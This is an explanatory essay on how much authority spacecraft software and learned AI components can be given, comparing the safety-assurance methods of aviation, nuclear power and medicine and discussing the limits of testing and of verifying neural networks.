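Kevin Murphy, NASA's acting chief AI officer, said in TechTarget's *GenAI's role in a return trek to the moon and beyond* that in fields such as space and medicine "it is humans who have the final say". If a large hole opens while the crew is asleep, the final human decision may be the threshold someone set in advance for the software to close the hatch.

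### What uncrewed spacecraft have been trusted with

Safe mode is the oldest and most widespread way of delegating authority to spacecraft software. It gives the software broad authority to stop what a spacecraft is doing, but very little to start anything new. This is acceptable because an uncrewed spacecraft can usually wait days for instructions.

In May 1999, NASA went much further and let an AI program run a spacecraft. The program, Remote Agent, flew on Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. It received goals rather than a list of timed commands, made its own plan, carried it out, and diagnosed faults using a model of the spacecraft. The morning after the experiment began, it failed to switch off the ion engine as planned. A timing error that had not shown up in ground tests had left two parts of the software waiting for each other. Engineers stopped the experiment and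 ran a shorter one three days later, in which Remote Agent dealt correctly with three simulated faults. It reset an electronics unit, ignored a sensor giving false readings, and switched to a steering mode that did not need the stuck thruster.

Remote Agent could therefore tell a failed sensor from a failed device, which was the diagnosis needed for the stuck valve in the carbon dioxide unit. But nobody had listed the failure that Remote Agent itself suffered, and people on Earth had to notice it. An ion engine that runs a few hours too long is a nuisance, but if life support software froze in the same way, the crew would be left with the valves in whatever positions they were in at the time.

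The Perseverance rover's team has given it narrower permissions. The team lets AEGIS choose rocks to study, and now also lets the rover work out its position by comparing its own images with maps made from orbit, without waiting for Earth.

The generative AI that planned two of the rover's drives had no authority, because engineers could reject its routes. For those drives, on 8 and 10 December 2025, Anthropic's Claude models identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples in orbital images and elevation data, according to TechTarget. The models were at level 5 at most on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, although their work was arguably more sophisticated than AEGIS's.

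NASA's Stennis Space Center has tested a broader kind of onboard software, called ASTRA, on a commercial satellite. Underwood, Figueroa and colleagues describe it as combining a digital copy of the equipment with tools to detect and diagnose anomalies, predict failures, and manage the mission. NASA announced in July 2025 that ASTRA was working in orbit and had met its primary objectives. ASTRA is a payload on the satellite, so its success does not mean anyone would entrust a whole spacecraft to it.

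### A mission without commands

AstroForge, a Californian company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to delegate nearly everything to software. Wall (2026), in *'Without a single command from the ground'*, reports that its Autonomy-1 spacecraft is meant to complete its mission in Earth orbit without receiving any command after it separates from its rocket, though it will send data down. An "intelligence model" called Solo is to make the decisions in flight, on top of AstroForge's conventional, rule-based flight software. Solo also has to support a NASA instrument that the spacecraft will carry.

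All of this comes from AstroForge itself. Its chief executive, Matt Gialich, says no mission has done this before. Sputnik 1 also had no command receiver, so his claim can apply only to spacecraft that have decisions to make. The company's record gives little reassurance so far. It could not activate the refining equipment on its first spacecraft, Brokkr-1, in 2023, and it lost the second, Odin, in 2025 after trouble establishing communications.

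The company planned to test Solo first in shadow mode, where the spacecraft records Solo's decisions but does not carry them out, on an asteroid mission called DeepSpace-2. That mission was due to launch in late 2026 on the same rocket as Intuitive Machines' third Moon lander. But Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) gives early 2027 as the target for that lander, and DeepSpace-2 would presumably slip with it.

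Autonomy-1 is booked on the first flight of Stoke Space's Nova rocket. *Stoke Space raises $1 billion for fully reusable rockets* (Dinner, 2026) also gave early 2027 for that flight. In November 2026, Tribou reported in *New Space Coast rocket coming* that Stoke had shipped the first stage to Florida and hoped to launch before the summer. AstroForge may therefore have little time to learn from the shadow flight before it gives Solo control, and the shadow flight could even come second. AstroForge would lose a spacecraft in a failure, but a company may take that risk with its own property.

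### Narrow or broad permissions

A permission written years ahead covers only the situations its writers foresaw. During the cooling loop failure of 2013, permission to restart the loop would have been enough for the first half hour. After that, controllers were working outside any plan. Eurasia Review points out that software can follow its rules perfectly on a flight for which the rules are wrong. It proposes authorising whole classes of action before launch and specifying the resources each may use.

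Broader permissions are much harder to check. The vehicle system manager that NASA tested on a simulated habitat could respond to 159 faults, which make 12,561 possible pairs and 657,359 groups of three. If each simulation took ten minutes, testing every pair once would take 87 days, and every group of three twelve and a half years. Faster computers would shorten that, but each run covers only one order and timing of the faults, and no run covers a fault that is missing from the list.

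Engineers can avoid part of this problem by limiting what the software may do to the ship instead of listing the faults that justify each action. The rule that seals an empty module when its pressure falls works equally well for a meteoroid hole, a cracked seal or an unforeseen cause. To check it, engineers have to establish the worst that sealing an empty module could do, which is much less work than predicting every leak. They also have to test the conditions the rule depends on. Eurasia Review recommends trials in which a blackout lasts longer than expected while measurements disagree, with engineers counting both avoidable damage and missed opportunities.

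Limits on effects fail when they forbid the right action. Venting a burning, unoccupied module to space might be the best way to put out the fire, but it would release 60 kg of air, and the example permission allows 3 kg. An astronaut who was awake could lift the limit in seconds. Controllers on Earth could also revise it during the voyage, after a near miss or new tests, because a 20-minute delay hardly matters for a rule that will apply for months.

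There is a good case, then, for giving the software broad permissions for reversible actions. If it seals an empty module for no reason, it causes an hour's inconvenience. For irreversible actions, narrow permissions carry less risk as long as someone on board can step in. That person may recognise a situation the rules do not cover, whereas nobody can check a broad permission well enough to know what it will allow.

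That argument assumes the crew can act, but NASA tells designers to consider a crew that can't. Designers could, for example, have the software's authority widen automatically if nobody answered an alarm for two minutes. But the crew might not have answered only because the alarm had failed, and the software would then have the most freedom when nobody was watching it.

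## Assurance methods from aviation, nuclear power and medicine

A limit on what software may do protects the crew only if the software stays within it. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medicine build automatic systems whose errors can kill people before anyone corrects them, and each field has its own way of deciding when to trust such a system.

### From a hazard to a target

Aviation has the most detailed method. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how manufacturers can show that an aircraft's equipment is safe. The same steps can be applied to an oxygen controller for the 100 cubic metre cabin in the earlier examples. The failure rates and crew responses used here are illustrative.

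Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list a system's functions and work out what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. They consider the causes later. The oxygen controller, for example, opens a valve to replace the oxygen that four people breathe. It can release too little or too much, with or without the crew noticing.

If the control system releases no oxygen, the partial pressure of oxygen falls by about 1 mmHg an hour. The crew can open the valve by hand if an alarm sounds, but none will if the oxygen sensor is stuck at a normal reading. After two days, the oxygen pressure is as low as at an altitude of 3,000 metres. As it falls further, the crew's judgement gets worse, which makes the fault harder to spot.

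If the sensor instead sticks at a low reading, the controller holds the valve open. If the valve then admits 1 kg of oxygen an hour more than the crew breathes, cabin pressure reaches NASA's maximum of 103 kPa after 2.6 hours. But the pressure software in the earlier example may vent up to 3 kg of gas. Although working correctly, it would hide the fault by holding the pressure there for another three hours. An alarm set just above 103 kPa would therefore not sound for about six hours. An hour later, oxygen makes up more than 25% of the air, the limit in that example, and any fire would burn more fiercely.

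Engineers then give each failure a severity class, which determines how rare it has to be and how much evidence the software needs. The probabilities below are the FAA's, and the counts of objectives come from Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools:

| Severity | Effect on an aircraft | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
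| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 (for reference only) | D | 26 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths among others on board | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |

A failure with no effect on safety has no probability limit, and its software (level E) has no objectives to meet. The FAA's catastrophic class includes incapacitation of the flight crew, which on a spacecraft means everyone aboard. An oxygen failure that nobody notices is therefore catastrophic, while the same failure with a clear alarm might be only major. The probability limit and software objectives thus depend on whether the engineers are right about what the crew will notice.

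The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation by British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures, so they divided that rate by 100. The FAA still uses the result because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but it does not regard the number as a forecast of accidents.

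The same arithmetic applies to a three-year Mars mission, which lasts 26,280 hours. If the ship had 100 possible catastrophic failures, each with a probability of one in a billion per hour, the chance of at least one would be 0.26%. A target of one in a thousand per mission for a single controller would allow 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, 38 times the aviation limit. If each of the 100 failures had a one in a thousand chance of occurring during the mission, the chance of at least one would be 9.5%.

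### Single failures and hidden failures

Aviation safety rules require that no single failure, however unlikely, be catastrophic. An oxygen controller with one sensor would break this rule, because a false reading could cause a fire or leave the crew short of oxygen.

Suppose the engineers add a separate valve that shuts off the supply when there is too much oxygen, and the controller and the shut-off valve each fail once in 100,000 hours. Nobody notices a broken shut-off valve until it has to close, so its failure is latent (hidden). One method the FAA accepts is to limit the time between checks so that this time multiplied by the failure rate is at most 1/1,000. For this valve, that means a test at least every 100 hours.

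With a test every 100 hours, the valve is broken 0.05% of the time on average, and both devices fail together about five times in a billion hours. A daily test cuts this to 1.2 times in a billion hours, which the FAA would accept as "on the order of" one in a billion. If nobody tested the valve, it would have a 23% chance of failing by the end of a three-year mission.

These figures hold only if the two devices fail independently. If both relied on the same oxygen sensor, one false reading would defeat both. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and its list of common causes includes lost power, local fires, shared sensors and errors in the requirements.

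### What evidence the software needs

Engineers can test every state that simple equipment may enter. The FAA acknowledges that this is impractical or impossible for complex software, so it instead accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding and correcting mistakes. The process becomes more rigorous as the possible harm increases.

Two guidelines published in December 2023 organise this work. SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) covers hazard assessment and failure analysis. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development of the whole system, which determines the software team's requirements and the software's level. The FAA's circular *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) recognises the previous edition, ARP4754A.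 According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, the FAA has not revised the circular to cite ARP4754B.

The software team then follows DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. It has to write plans and requirements, trace each requirement to the code and tests that fulfil it, and control every change. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do many of the checks. Tests must run every statement in the code at level C, and at level B they must also make each decision in the code come out both true and false.

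At Level A, engineers also have to show that each condition in a decision affects the result by itself. For example, a rule might release oxygen only if the level is low, two sensors agree and no fire alarm is sounding. These three conditions have eight combinations, but the minimum is four tests, one in which all the conditions hold and three in which only one condition fails, a different one each time. With more conditions, engineers can skip a larger share of the combinations. LDRA's *DO-178C structural coverage analysis* gives an example of a decision with six conditions, which has 64 combinations but needs only seven tests. Engineers also have to account for differences between the code they wrote and the code that the compiler produced from it.

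If the engineers forgot about the hatch between the sensors and the valve, none of the four oxygen tests would reveal the oversight. With the hatch closed, the controller would keep feeding oxygen into one module according to readings from the other, even though the code met its requirement. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the unstated argument behind DO-178C and finds that it relies fundamentally on the system requirements and on a separate safety process. If either is wrong, level A software will reliably carry out the mistake.

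DO-178C doesn't measure how often software fails. Nobody has shown that a level A program fails less than once in a billion hours, although tables such as Rapita's list a failure rate beside each level.

### Why testing cannot supply the number

The obvious way to measure the failure rate would be to run the software and wait. If it fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the test must be so long that software with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of passing:

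e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

For the oxygen controller, r is 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The test would have to run for about 79 million hours without a failure, which would take 9,000 years on one unit or 90 years on 100 units. If a failure occurred, the engineers would have to correct the program and, strictly speaking, start the test again.

Butler and Finelli at NASA's Langley Research Center used the same exponential model in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour flight, they calculated that the expected wait for a single failure would be 114 years, even with 10,000 copies running at once. They also considered whether engineers could predict the final failure rate from how it falls as they remove bugs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per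 input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take 340,000 years.

A faster simulation could shorten the test. The 9,000 years equal 3,000 missions of three years each, which 100 computers could finish in 33 days if each ran at 1,000 times real speed. Butler and Finelli concede that testing can work for a slow system that engineers can run much faster than real time, though they doubt that many real-time systems qualify. A cabin oxygen controller might qualify, because oxygen levels change over hours.

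Thirty-three days of simulation would yield a meaningful figure, but only for the controller in the simulated cabin. The 3,000 missions would include a closed hatch only if someone had thought to simulate one. Software would also have to check whether each of the controller's actions was right, and the programmers' misunderstanding could be built into that software too. This kind of testing is well worth doing, especially to find bugs that depend on a long sequence of events, like the timing error that stopped Remote Agent on Deep Space 1.

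Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic than Butler and Finelli. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. But he agrees that quantifying reliability will not be practical in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability.

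### What redundancy changes

Redundancy protects well against parts wearing out. If three oxygen sensors have separate power supplies and are in different places, engineers can reasonably treat their physical failures as nearly independent, and a vote among the sensors masks one bad reading.

Running the same program on three computers does not protect against a bug in that program, because all three have it. On Ariane 5's first flight, in 1996, the rocket's two navigation units ran identical software. They shut down within a tenth of a second of each other when a number grew too large for the memory reserved for it, and the rocket broke up seconds later.

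The natural remedy is to have separate teams write different programs. Butler and Finelli calculate the benefit for three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. The system fails only when at least two versions are wrong at the same time. This happens about once in 100 million hours if the versions fail independently, but could happen as often as once in 100 hours if they don't.

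Experiments suggest that programmers make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson commissioned 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that this dependence can be impossible to detect in any practical test. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume independence and claim a reliability hundreds of times too high.

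Using two different programs can still make a system safer, because some bugs will occur in only one of them. But engineers cannot multiply the two failure rates and use the product in a safety analysis.

### The 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show how the aviation method can fail at its first step. The US accident investigator's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) examines how Boeing assessed MCAS, a function that pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. A high reading from either of two sensors was enough to activate it.

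Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply to major hazards, so this classification allowed a design in which one bad sensor could activate the system. Boeing had reasoned that pilots would recognise the resulting movement immediately, counter it with the controls and, if it continued, follow a procedure they already knew.

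Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would. It did not simulate a failed sensor, which would also have shaken the control column and triggered warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots in the accidents faced all of these at once. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered each push until the last few, which they countered only partly.

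Boeing's assumption about pilots' reaction time was also wrong. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman as saying that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed".

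The pilots could override MCAS with two switches on the control stand that disconnected the motor it used. A different crew had used them to save the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before it crashed. The Ethiopian Airlines crew appears to have used them too, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The recorded data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cut-out position shortly before impact, when MCAS activated again.

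All of this could happen again with an oxygen controller. Engineers might classify a stuck sensor as "major" because the crew can shut a valve, then test that assumption with astronauts who expect the fault and hear only one alarm. In flight, the crew might hear warnings about pressure, venting and tank levels before anything indicated an oxygen problem. A fair test would have to start with the failed sensor and reproduce everything that follows from it.

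In its 2024 guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning, and to consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. It still holds that the probability of crew error cannot be usefully calculated. The analysis therefore gives a failure probability for a valve but relies on judgement about whether the crew will close it.

### Nuclear power assumes that the software fails

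Nuclear regulators have no figure for the probability of a shared software fault, so they assume that such a fault disables the protection system and ask whether the plant would survive.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has followed this approach since 1993. For each accident in a plant's safety analysis, the applicant assumes that a shared fault has disabled the digital protection system. If the consequences would be unacceptable, the plant must have a different means of protection that the same fault is unlikely to affect. Operators also need displays and controls that do not depend on the protection computers, so that they can start critical safety functions by hand. If the applicant relies on operators to do this, they must have enough time to act. Since 2023, the commission has also let applicants use risk estimates to decide how much protection a shared fault requires.

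Diversity means doing the same job in different ways. A backup can use another manufacturer's equipment, measure another quantity, or use no software. Sizewell B in England has a computer-based protection system and a second one built from magnetic logic. Defence in depth means having several layers of protection. If normal control fails, another layer shuts the reactor down, and others cool and contain it.

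For the oxygen controller, the simplest diverse protection may be a narrow supply pipe, which limits flow without software or sensors. If the pipe cannot pass more than 0.3 kg an hour, oxygen takes about 41 hours to reach 25% of the air instead of seven, even with the valve stuck open and the crew at rest. The narrow pipe also prevents the controller from restoring oxygen quickly after a leak, so the crew would need a larger valve that they open by hand.

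Diversity has drawbacks. The Space Shuttle had four computers with the same flight software and a fifth with a backup program from a different contractor. The backup never had to take over in flight, but a timing mismatch between it and the primary computers postponed the Shuttle's first launch by two days in April 1981. A small crew also has to learn and maintain each additional system.

A reactor, like a crewed cabin, does not become safe as soon as it is switched off, because its fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling for a long time.

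### Medicine prepares for a broken loop

Some ventilators for premature babies resemble the oxygen controller even more closely. They measure blood oxygen through the skin and adjust the oxygen supply without waiting for a nurse. The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 covers the development of such physiologic closed-loop controllers, which use measurements from a patient's body to adjust treatment.

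One of its main topics is what happens when the loop breaks, for instance because a sensor falls off. The equipment then needs a simpler fallback mode that does not rely on the lost measurement, and an alarm to alert staff to the change. The MiniMed 670G insulin pump, for example, can deliver insulin at a fixed rate for up to 90 minutes when glucose readings are missing or doubtful. If the problem persists, the pump returns to manual mode and the patient takes over.

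A fixed flow would be a good fallback for the oxygen controller. At NASA's rates, four people use between 3.1 kg of oxygen a day at rest and 4.3 kg if they all exercise. If the controller can no longer rely on its sensors, it could sound an alarm and release oxygen at 3.7 kg a day. The partial pressure would then take about 33 hours to drift from the middle of NASA's target range to the top if everyone rested, or to the bottom if everyone exercised. Even if the crew only rested, oxygen would take about 11 days to reach 25% of the air.

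Thirty-three hours is ample time to consult Earth from anywhere on the way to Mars, except during a solar conjunction. A good fallback can therefore give people time to discuss a fault that would otherwise be urgent. But the fallback has to start promptly, and it works only if the controller can detect that its readings are wrong. A sensor stuck at a plausible value would not trigger the fallback, so the controller needs a second measurement for comparison.

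The medical approach also assumes that somebody is nearby to answer the alarm. In intensive care, that is a nurse who is awake and trained to respond. The Food and Drug Administration warned in its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices that users can become complacent and lose the skill to take over. Those users work with patients every day, whereas an astronaut might have to control oxygen by hand for the first time two years after training for it.

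### NASA's own rules

NASA combines parts of all these approaches. Under its technical requirements, a crewed spacecraft must tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophic event. A safety analysis determines whether it must tolerate more, and whether the backup should be of a different kind. Emergency equipment does not count towards this tolerance, so oxygen masks would not make up for a controller that a single failure could disable.

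Another requirement, similar to the nuclear approach, is that the spacecraft must be able to mitigate hazardous behaviour by critical software if that behaviour could be catastrophic. NASA requires this because engineers can rarely prove that complex software is free of such behaviour.

NPR 7150.2D (2022), NASA's directive on software engineering, puts software for crewed spacecraft in Class A, its strictest class. For safety-critical components, it requires the same test coverage of decisions as DO-178C does at level A. It also limits how many branches a routine may contain, unless the project justifies an exception. No single software event may be able to start an identified hazard, and the software must respond to abnormal conditions quickly enough to prevent one. NASA-STD-8739.8B (2022) sets tasks for the people who check that these requirements are met, including analyzing how software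 could cause or fail to control each hazard.

The directive requires an operator to take at least two independent actions to override a safety-critical function. This protects the crew from a slip of the hand, but the second action takes time. The extra time matters little for an oxygen fault that develops over hours, but it might use up most of the few seconds an astronaut has to stop a closing hatch.

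These rules cover how engineers build and check software and, like DO-178C, do not produce a failure rate for it. NASA sets numerical targets for whole missions. It required commercial capsules to have an estimated chance of losing the crew no higher than 1 in 270 on a flight to the ISS. Such an estimate has to include the chance of software failure, which nobody can measure directly.

### What a Mars crew cannot borrow

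Part of aviation's confidence comes from experience after certification. The FAA accepts a good service record on similar equipment as evidence, and lets manufacturers use operating data to adjust cautious assumptions. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would accumulate the controller's 79 million hours in 26 years.

A Mars ship would have no fleet to provide operating data, and the ISS is a poor substitute. People have lived there continuously since November 2000, about 227,000 hours. The station's equipment has failed often, but even if one oxygen controller had worked without failure for all that time, engineers could claim with 95% confidence only that its chance of failing on a three-year mission was below about 29%.

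Experience can also be misleading when conditions change. The navigation software that failed on Ariane 5 had worked on Ariane 4, whose slower sideways acceleration never produced a number too large for the software to handle. Life support software that had worked well on the ISS would, on a distant spacecraft, be used with different cabin volumes, different equipment and a crew without constant help from the ground.

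Aircraft also fly for hours at a time, and mechanics can inspect them between flights. The FAA notes that a slow loss of fluid, harmless on an average flight, may become critical on a longer one. A Mars ship makes a single flight of perhaps 26,000 hours, so small leaks and hidden failures can accumulate for years unless the crew finds them.

An airliner in trouble can usually divert. The FAA considers a failure more severe when the diversion is long, and the longest diversion regulators have approved for a twin-engine airliner with one engine out is a little over six hours. A spacecraft on the way to Mars may be months from the nearest safe place. A failure that would be major on an airliner that could soon land might have to count as catastrophic on the spacecraft.

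Nuclear plants and hospitals can call for outside help as well. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the US nuclear industry set up two depots that can send pumps and generators to any American plant within 24 hours. A hospital can replace a faulty ventilator in minutes. If the oxygen controller failed on a Mars mission, the crew would have to rely on its fallback until they had repaired the controller with the parts on board.

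## Evidence for learned controllers and language models

Assurance methods in aviation, nuclear power and medicine start from a design that someone can explain. A learned component gets its behavior from training on data rather than from a programmer, so much of the usual evidence is unavailable.

Engineers might accept that loss because learned components can do some things that written rules do badly. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility and flight path prediction as examples. On a Mars ship, a good candidate would be a detector that recognises failing carbon dioxide removal equipment from small changes in a dozen sensor readings, well before the cabin air gets worse. That detector is the main example here, and its figures are illustrative.

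### What training breaks

Suppose the detector is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. During training, a program adjusts the weights, often thousands of them, until the network outputs "healthy" for example readings from working equipment and "failing" for the other examples.

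An inspector can trace a conventional alarm to a line of code, but no single weight in a neural network corresponds to a requirement. Slides on SAE International and EUROCAE's draft aviation standard for machine learning, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), identify this as the gap in current certification, because a machine produced the low-level design and nobody can trace it directly to the function's requirements.

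Structural coverage is still easy to measure, but it means very little. A single test runs every multiplication in the network. The only decisions in the code are the checks of whether each unit's total is positive, and a modest set of varied inputs will make most of those checks come out both ways. Engineers could get close to the strictest coverage target in an afternoon without learning whether the detector recognises a stuck valve.

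Engineers can also conclude less from tests of a neural network. A network that gives the right answer at 69 and 60 kPa may be wrong at 65, and engineers have no written rule to check. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* makes the related point that high accuracy is not enough, because engineers must also find out where a model's performance declines, for instance with incomplete sensor data or an unusual equipment failure.

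All of this is harder for life support because failures are rare. If the detector catches all 29 separate failures in a test, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of such failures. To claim at least 99% with the same confidence, they need a test in which it catches all of 299 failures. The ISS has had about 1.7 urgent failures a year across all its systems. At that rate, 299 failures would take about 176 years to occur, and few would involve carbon dioxide.

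Recording more data from each failure doesn't solve the problem. A ten-hour failure recorded every minute yields 600 readings but is still one failure. If some of those readings go into training and the rest into the test, the detector can score well by recognising the same failure again.

The equipment also ages. If new beds remove 90% of the carbon dioxide that passes through them and lose half a percentage point a month, a detector that has learned to report a failure below 80% would raise an alarm in month 20, even though the beds had only aged. If engineers add data from old beds to the training set to prevent this, a new bed that suddenly drops to 80% may look normal. The crew size changes too. If two of the four astronauts leave for the surface of Mars and removal then fails, carbon dioxide rises half as fast, and a detector that relies on the carbon dioxide level in the cabin takes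 about twice as long to detect the failure.

### Rules in draft

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, written after meetings with industry in 2023 and 2024, points out that conventional techniques assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design. The roadmap acknowledges that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, and calls for different methods for each.

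Europe has gone further towards making rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), published a first proposal in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a separate concept paper on more advanced systems for comment.

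The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, drew about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and missed its June 2026 target. In October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft due at the end of the year. In November 2024, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) published a machine learning handbook, the only one of these documents written for spacecraft.

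| Document | Evidence it asks for | What it leaves out | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's 2025 proposal | A declared operating domain, representative and traceable data, tests of performance and robustness, monitoring in use | Reinforcement learning, generative AI, learning during operation, the most critical functions | Proposal |
| EASA's 2026 concept paper | Similar evidence, extended to reinforcement learning and to systems with little or no human supervision | Binding requirements | Draft guidance; comments closed in August |
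| SAE International and EUROCAE's ARP6983 / ED-324 | A hazard assessment, requirements for performance and data quality, a controlled learning process | Everything but supervised learning with a fixed model; functions above level C; security and human factors | Draft |
| FAA's roadmap | No fixed list; the designer must justify that the system is safe under existing requirements | Ethics and wider effects on society | Plan, not a rule |
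| ECSS handbook | Guidance on developing, verifying and validating machine learning functions | Binding requirements | Published |

None of these documents binds NASA, but the exclusions show what experts think they can assure so far. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying it deliberately limits how critical the first AI systems may be. The first issue of ARP6983 covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the correct answer. Engineers could use the standard for the carbon dioxide detector if a missed failure had no worse than "major" consequences, which correspond to level C, but not for a learned oxygen controller, because an unnoticed oxygen failure is catastrophic and calls for level A. The standard also excludes the habitat controllers that researchers trained by reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a study of that gap for June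 2027.

EASA also classifies AI by how it works with people. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. He gave 2050 as the date for approvals at Level 3B, where nobody can override the system. That is 11 years after the 2039 departures in McBrayer and colleagues' trajectories. These forecasts may prove wrong, but spacecraft designers cannot count on aviation to have a finished method they can use.

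The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can understand or trace, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. The first products have limited roles. In October 2025, AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, described a camera system called PilotEye that was still going through certification. It looks for birds, gliders and parachutes and alerts the pilot, as a backup to existing traffic warnings.

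### Declaring where the detector works

Engineers who can't trace a network's behaviour to requirements can still state the conditions in which they have evidence for it. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of EASA's concept paper, explains that EASA treats these conditions, the operating domain, as a "proxy" for traceability. An inspector who can't identify the rule behind an answer can still check whether the network was operating within the declared boundaries when it produced that answer.

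For the detector, the domain might be two to four people, a cabin pressure of 95 to 103 kPa, a temperature of 18 to 27 °C and beds up to three years old. Engineers need data from the whole domain, including combinations such as old beds in a warm cabin with two people. Dividing six such quantities into five bands each gives 15,625 combinations, and a ground test of a few months will cover only a small part of them.

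The detector also tends to leave its domain during emergencies, when the crew most needs it. A leak that lowers cabin pressure to 90 kPa would do this. The crew would then have to treat the detector's accuracy as unknown, even if its output happened to be right.

Checking each reading against its permitted range is easy, but it misses unfamiliar combinations. Suppose the fan's current and the airflow almost always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.95. A worn bearing can produce low airflow with high current, although each reading by itself is ordinary. A standard measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes the correlation into account:

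distance² = (a² + b² − 2rab) ÷ (1 − r²)

The two readings, a and b, are each measured in standard deviations from their own average, and r is the correlation between them. If both readings are one standard deviation above average, the distance is about 1. If the airflow is one standard deviation below average and the current is one above, the distance is 6.3, and the software should report that it has no data on this state.

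The network's own confidence cannot replace this check, because common kinds of network can be almost certain of their answers to inputs that are nothing like the training data. The distance shows that a state is unfamiliar but not whether it is dangerous, so a new kind of failure and a healthy fan from another manufacturer may produce equally large distances.

### What researchers have proved about small networks

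Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a range, whereas testing checks only a sample of inputs. The best-known example concerns ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An early version stored its advice in a table of about two gigabytes. This was too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried to prove that the networks had certain properties.

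Each network has 300 units. Fixing which units pass on their totals and which pass on zero reduces the network to a linear formula, and a standard algorithm can then search an entire range of inputs for a violation. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids listing them all by splitting a unit into its two cases only when the search requires it and discarding combinations that no input can produce.

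One property was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they checked, over the whole specified range of distances, angles and speeds. Other attempts ran out of time, and the search found inputs that violated some properties. Such counterexamples are useful because engineers might have tested for years without trying those inputs.

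These proofs concern a single piece of advice, not whether the aircraft stay apart over a series of advisories. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined the series and found encounters in which the networks led to a collision, even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. The networks were prototypes, so this finding does not apply to the ACAS Xu system that the aviation industry later standardised. It does show that a network can have every property someone proved and still give advice that leads to a collision.

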